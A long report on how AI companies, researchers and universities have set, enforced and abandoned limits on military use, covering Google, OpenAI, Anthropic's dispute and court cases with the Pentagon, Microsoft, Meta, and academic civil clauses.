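Turner proposed a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides but didn't name one. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes, but the president can dismiss whoever holds the post, as President Trump did in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and would be more independent, but it can only report its findings, not order an officer to stop. An auditor also needs to know what the supplier forbade. If the contract permits all lawful uses, the protest profiles might not count as a violation.

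### A review body without a veto

Turner's framework also lets a company check its own contracts. A review body of seven senior staff would assess any contract that might involve targeting or profiling, normally within ten working days and before anyone signs it. Google's chief scientist would appoint the members, at least four from AI research, two from teams that work with governments and one from another field, such as the law of war.

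Two or three members would have top-secret clearance. They would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, perhaps saying that reviewers had too little time to check each target. If the others found a summary inadequate, they could vote for a second cleared person to read the details. Turner kept most members uncleared so that secrecy rules couldn't silence the whole body.

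He argues that such a summary is an employee's professional judgment about the company's product, so the government has no authority to classify it. The Pentagon might disagree, and a cleared employee who gets this wrong could face prosecution. The framework offers her an outside lawyer and excuses her from reporting if that lawyer confirms a serious legal risk, so the other members might hear nothing in the most sensitive cases.

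The body could find a contract non-compliant but couldn't block it. To go ahead anyway, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to make the decision personally and explain it in writing. Each year, the company's AI staff would see how many times leaders had overridden a finding and whether the body still disagreed. A large majority of the body could also take its objection to the company's board. The body could veto only the removal of the tools that detect violations and suspend customers.

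Counting overrides is meant to deter executives from decisions they would be embarrassed to see counted. Google's history gives mixed evidence for this, since it gave up Project Maven after staff protests but signed its classified deal in 2026 despite the employees' letter. Its leaders already knew that many employees objected to that deal, so they would have learned nothing new from a count of overrides.

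If leaders overrode a finding in February, most employees might not hear until the following January, when the count would show one override. They would not learn which contract it concerned or why it happened. The written explanation would stay confidential under attorney-client privilege. Turner chose this partly to make the plan attractive to the company's lawyers, but it would also keep the explanation from people who sued the company after a wrongful strike.

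Disclosure therefore can't replace a veto when a single contract matters a great deal and the company's leaders have made up their minds. But it could still do some good over several years, because a company would find it hard to pretend it had kept its principles if its own experts had counted nine overrides. Leaders could dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing every unresolved finding. Google gave no such warning when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

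A veto would give executives more reason to fill the body with allies or abolish it. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replied that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same crisis with more money at stake and nobody watching. Yet his own design relies heavily on one executive, the chief scientist, who appoints the members and can remove them with a written explanation.

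### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In at least one recent case, a supplier, Microsoft, cut off a military customer. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and a company review published in May 2025 found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms. In August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls.

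Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. They reviewed Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, but not the unit's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. In September, Microsoft said it had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, and it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Microsoft could do this because the unit was using its commercial cloud, which resembles Turner's first tier. It could not have done so on an air-gapped system. Even on the commercial cloud, it was journalists with sources inside the unit who detected the breach, about three years after the surveillance system began operating. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's enforcement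 of its own rule doesn't seem to have ended the surveillance.

### Meta's licence and Chinese military researchers

A licence for an open model is even weaker, because the supplier gives away the model itself. Meta's licence for Llama banned military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the Chinese army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT for military intelligence and decision-making.

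Reporters found the breach in papers that the researchers had published. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. The model's 13 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a cheap memory stick. A Chinese court was unlikely to make the army delete its copies.

A licence has more force against people who could lose something by breaking it. An American defence contractor that ignored Meta's terms would have risked a lawsuit at home. Days after the Reuters report, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban. The ban then no longer applied to the military users Meta could most easily have sued, and Chinese military researchers could still ignore it.

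### Staff who can refuse or report

Employees can sometimes see what their managers can't. One of OpenAI's cleared engineers at a military headquarters might notice the protest profiles on a colleague's screen. She would then have to decide whom she can lawfully tell, since her manager in San Francisco may have no clearance. According to Tillipman, Altman has told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". That doesn't forbid her from reporting a breach, but it might make her less confident that anyone wants to hear about it.

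Turner's framework would let her report it, under her own name or anonymously, to compliance staff outside the sales organisation. Someone with clearance would take the report if it involved classified information, and the staff would have ten working days to assess it. US law also protects employees of defence contractors who report certain legal violations to an inspector general or Congress. That protection helps if the profiles are illegal, but much less if they are lawful and break only the company's own rule. It doesn't cover giving classified documents to a journalist.

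The framework also gives employees a right to refuse. An employee assigned to a government deployment could ask whether it met the company's standards. If she learned that leaders had overridden a finding that it didn't, the company couldn't make her continue or count a transfer request against her in a performance review.

Only researchers assigned to a deployment can use this right. A researcher who improves the main Gemini model for every customer isn't assigned to one, so she couldn't use the right even if the Pentagon relied on her work. She could report a suspected violation, but she is unlikely to see one.

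### What one person can enforce

A researcher can't audit an army, but she can negotiate the terms of her own work before she starts. These terms cover what she is asked to do, whether she may publish, and what happens if she leaves, so she will be in the best position to notice a breach. She should get them in her contract, since a manager's verbal promise is hard to prove and a company can usually change an internal policy.

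A researcher should ask who may delay publication of a paper, for how long and on what grounds. A reasonable clause might give the funder 30 days to check the paper for classified or confidential information, but no power to object to its conclusions. University researchers working with the Pentagon may face a standard clause that forbids contractors to release even unclassified information without approval. The clause exempts work that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. A researcher should see that determination before she hires a student whose thesis depends on the project.

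A contract clause protecting the right to publish cannot cover classified results. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. Researchers who want to warn the public about military AI have reason to consider this obligation before applying for a clearance.

A researcher's reassignment clause should list the tasks she won't do, because she and her employer could disagree about what counts as "unethical work". It might say that she won't build, tune or test software that selects people or places to attack, and that if her employer asks her to, it must offer her a comparable job at the same pay within 60 days. She also needs a right to ask which customers use her work. Otherwise, she could spend a year improving a targeting system without knowing it, because her manager calls it "object recognition".

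Exit terms determine whether a researcher can afford to use her other terms. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A researcher should check that she can't lose her vested shares by leaving, and that she may explain why she left as long as she reveals no secrets. Turner wanted members of his review body who resigned over a finding to be able to tell the company's AI staff that they had done so, without anyone's approval.

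A famous scientist can probably get all these terms, but a new graduate may get none unless a union negotiates them for everyone. Paid notice would be especially valuable to a researcher on a US H-1B work visa, who generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

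## Whether the lines have held under pressure

A line that nobody can enforce may still hold if the people who drew it keep to it. Since 2018, AI companies and thousands of researchers have made promises about military work and then come under pressure to drop them. Universities have a longer history of this. A promise can survive while the military work moves elsewhere, so both are worth checking.

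### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's usage policy once forbade "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words on January 10, 2024, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. The new policy still barred users from developing weapons or hurting people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA.

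OpenAI changed its rule on military use when no government had publicly threatened it and its staff had not revolted as Google's did in 2018. The old rule was broad and clear, but OpenAI could rewrite it at any time. Eleven months after the change, it was working with Anduril on counter-drone systems, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply classified networks.

Google's line lasted longer. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, so Google would lose little money by giving it up. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October, it withdrew from a competition for a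 $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

The principles had therefore cost Google a chance at substantial revenue. But they never ruled out military work in general, and in December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's next large cloud contract. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. The update cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", but Turner points out that this cannot be true.

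Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Managers can apply that test to a particular proposal, such as the drone-swarm competition that Google left in February 2026. The test is much harder to apply to a contract that allows any lawful use, because nobody at Google knows what the uses will be.

By the time Google signed its classified contract in April 2026, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms and OpenAI had accepted them. Turner had warned managers that Google was likely to give in, partly because it had many government contracts and was fighting antitrust cases. The bans that might have prevented the contract had been removed more than a year earlier.

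### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic kept its last two limits when the government demanded their removal.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to an undisputed account cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the model being insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be a danger to national security to justify the first and essential to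 justify the second.

Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company, even on projects unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*.

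Hegseth signed a formal determination afterwards, on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet the Pentagon was still negotiating, and told Anthropic after the announcements that "we are very close here".

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company gave the courts evidence that the label might lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

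The company said dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have had commercial reasons to refuse, since its promise to be careful helps it recruit staff and attract customers. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, the law at issue in that case. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It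 argued only that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy anything. She accepted that it could choose its own suppliers and rejected Anthropic's separate claim about the constitutional separation of powers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case.

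That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that act. In April the court refused to suspend Hegseth's decision while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

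Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest press account of the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

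Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse to direct a drone swarm, and announced this, that would seem to count as manipulation under the majority's reading, even though nobody had been deceived.

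Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which she thought showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning seems justified. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of these companies, but the Pentagon singled out the one that had refused its contract term.

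The two courts also described the cause of the dispute differently. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on AI policy. Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, so the two views do not quite contradict each other directly. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about Section 3252, which it considered a narrower law.

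### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations filed a brief supporting the request, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before finding a justification for it, and that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully.

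Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear Anthropic's case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, it had apparently not decided whether to rehear this one.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling against the other label remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal it. Anthropic has kept its limits, but it hasn't established that a supplier can insist on such limits without punishment.

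### The 2018 pledge at Google DeepMind

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. They included Google DeepMind, its co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg, Jeff Dean, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI later accepted the Pentagon's terms.

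DeepMind had made an even broader promise before that. According to Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 prohibited any military or intelligence use of its technology.

Most of what the public knows about what happened to the pledge inside Google comes from Alex Turner. In January 2026, after federal officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic the following month, he turned to Google's military negotiations. By his account, about 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March.

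Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and proposed that Dean lead the review body in Turner's draft framework. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then sent the framework to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff gave it a first look, but the senior staff never told Turner what they thought. Managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that it had signed one.

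Turner also found little help outside the company. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. At a conference in February, he agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and promised a poll of its members, but neither the statement nor the poll appeared. Turner recalls that Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage. He also recalls hearing that one reason for the association's silence was that Anthropic had already spoken for itself.

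Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9 without another job. He argued that anyone who had signed the pledge should explain how staying was consistent with it, say openly that they no longer stood by it, or resign.

Hassabis has given reasons for staying engaged. He thinks Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. He had wanted a semi-independent structure for DeepMind that didn't depend on anyone's goodwill, but settled for influence within Google after the company refused. These are reasons to cooperate with armed forces, but they don't explain what the pledge still forbids.

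A signatory could reply that agreeing to a contract that fails to rule out autonomous weapons does not amount to supporting them. Turner rejects this because Google is supplying its best AI to a military that wants such weapons, and Google has given up the power to restrict their use. The pledge's wording doesn't settle the matter. A robotics engineer in 2018 could tell whether she was building an autonomous weapon, but the pledge has no guidance for someone who improves a general-purpose model that an army then buys.

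By early August, Dean had left Google. Turner said that this honoured the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon contract. Dean left at least three months after the deal, so his departure is weak evidence that the pledge influenced him. Turner also inferred that Dean never threatened to resign over the contract, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding provision. This is a guess, because Google's leaders might have preferred losing Dean to fighting the government.

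Other resignations had a clearer connection. Research engineer Sofia Liguori, whose last day was October 20, wrote that she had been on leave since Google signed the agreement and no longer believed the company's technology would have a net positive effect on society. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned earlier that month and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified work was neither meaningful nor sufficient. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that other employees had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns.

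None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

### What researchers said they would do

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on such weapons.

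Actual resignations have been much rarer. About a dozen people left Google in 2018 after some 4,000 signed the Maven letter, or roughly three for every 1,000 signatures. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work. If 31 percent of them had resigned, about 180 would have left, but only three of the company's researchers are publicly known to have left over the deal.

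The comparison is rough. Some people may have threatened to resign in private, which would count towards the 31 percent but leave no public record. Some may still be looking for jobs. Google hadn't announced that it was building autonomous weapons, so an employee could have answered sincerely in 2019 and still not think the contract crossed her line. Only about one in six of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

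Opinion outside academic conferences may be friendlier to militaries. In another survey from around the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in the United States about Pentagon-funded research, and most were positive or neutral. No recent survey appears to repeat the question about resigning, and the answers might be quite different after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war with Iran and the treatment of Anthropic.

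### Universities that drew lines

During the Vietnam War, students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology protested against its Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance computers for the Apollo moon missions and guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. MIT first tried to steer the laboratory towards civilian work but struggled to find enough funding for it. In 1970 the university decided to give the laboratory up, and in 1973 it became an independent nonprofit company, now called Draper.

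MIT's separation from the laboratory has lasted for more than fifty years. The laboratory continued its weapons work and designed guidance for Trident missiles a short distance from the campus. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, a larger military research centre outside the city. The protesters got missile guidance work out of the university, but there is no sign that they slowed it down.

In Germany, many universities have adopted a "civil clause" that commits them to research for peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 institutions now have one. The wording ranges from a refusal of all research with military aims to a general hope for peace, and few clauses set out what happens if a professor breaks them. Separate institutes and companies do much of Germany's defence research, so the clauses may have affected where it takes place more than how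 much is done.

State governments can change the rules without the universities' agreement. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a commitment to peaceful research into its higher education law in 2014, and a new government removed it in 2019. In 2024 Bavaria went further and banned civil clauses. No Bavarian university had one at the time, but the ban prevented university senates from adopting one in the future. The law also allowed the state to require cooperation with the armed forces when this was necessary for national security.

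Japan's main body of scientists, the Science Council, promised in 1950 never to do research for war and repeated the promise in 1967. The promise came under pressure in 2015, when the defence ministry began offering grants for basic research with possible military uses. University researchers submitted 58 applications that year. In 2017 the council reaffirmed its earlier statements and warned that the programme gave the government too much influence over research. Several universities told their staff not to apply, and by 2018 university applications had fallen to 12.

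This is one of the better examples of a line changing what researchers did, although university applications had begun to fall before the council spoke. The line has since weakened. In 2020 the prime minister refused, without explanation, to appoint six scholars the council had nominated. In 2022 the council acknowledged that military research is hard to separate from civilian research. Applications from universities passed 100 in 2025, and a new law turned the council into a separate corporation in October 2026.

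The quickest result came in South Korea. In February 2018 the technology university KAIST opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He replied almost immediately that KAIST had no such plans, and the boycott ended within days.

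The centre stayed open. Its announced projects had included navigation for large unmanned submarines and software to support commanders, and the promise did not clearly rule out either. If KAIST had never intended to build autonomous weapons, as its president said, the boycott secured a public commitment without changing any research. No outside group had the right to inspect the centre afterwards.

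### What the lasting lines had in common

| Line | Who could change it | What called for a refusal | Whether rivals had the same rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | OpenAI alone | Any military use | No | Dropped in 2024 |
| Google's bans on weapons and surveillance | Google alone | A system's main purpose | No | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic's two limits | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | A demand to remove either limit | No | Kept, but the Pentagon turned to rivals |
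| The 2018 pledge | Each signatory | Unclear for general-purpose models | Only if they had signed | Signatories disagree about what it requires |
| MIT's separation from its laboratory | MIT | Ownership of the laboratory | No | Kept, but the work moved |
| German civil clauses | Universities and state parliaments | Usually a project's military aim | Only some | Many remain, but Bavaria bans them |
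| Japan's Science Council statements | The council, with each university deciding how to apply them | An application to the ministry's fund | Loosely, across Japan | Strong for some years, then weaker |
| The KAIST boycott | The boycotters | The lack of a promise on human control | Not applicable | Ended with a promise, and the centre stayed open |

Precise wording was not enough by itself to keep a boundary in place. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses even though the wording left little room for argument. Vague wording did make it easier to avoid a decision, as the 2018 pledge shows.

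A named trigger seems to matter more, because people then know when they have to act. The KAIST boycotters wanted one promise from one person. Anthropic had to answer a specific demand by 5 p.m. on a Friday. Google's staff had a similar trigger in 2018, when a named contract was about to come up for renewal. In 2026 they were objecting to secret negotiations, and they learned of the deal only after Google had signed it.

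Lines also hold better when someone else has to agree before they can change. Google and OpenAI could each remove a ban by publishing a new web page. Anthropic's limits were already in its agreement with the Pentagon, so officials had to ask the company to give them up, and the request turned into a public dispute. But Anthropic's founders built the company around AI safety, and that might have been enough to make it refuse even if the limits had been only in its own policy.

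Competitors rarely had the same rule. Japanese universities came closest to sharing one, because each university that turned down the ministry's money knew that many others were doing the same. Among the AI companies, each refusal gave rivals a chance to win the customer, and OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's refusal the next day. A company can hold a line alone, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic had to give up a customer that its competitors were willing to serve.

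Scarce skills protected people less than they might have hoped. In 2018 Google feared losing AI researchers more than it valued a $9 million contract. By 2026 the Pentagon's demands affected the whole company, and the same kind of protest failed. Claude was also scarce while it was the only leading model cleared for classified networks, but it lost that advantage once the Pentagon approved others.

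These are only eight cases, and they are not independent. The same officials pressured the AI companies in the same months, and each company was watching what happened to the others. The cases also became public mostly because of a dispute. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm competition became known only because Bloomberg reported it months later, and other companies may have turned down projects or given in to pressure without anyone finding out.

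Legal protection could change more than any other feature in the next few months. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to label an American supplier a security risk for insisting on a limit. Individuals in the United States also have little protection, because most employers there can dismiss someone for refusing an assignment. A Bavarian professor has more protection. Her university is not allowed to adopt a civil clause, but Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, which should still let her decline a military project herself.
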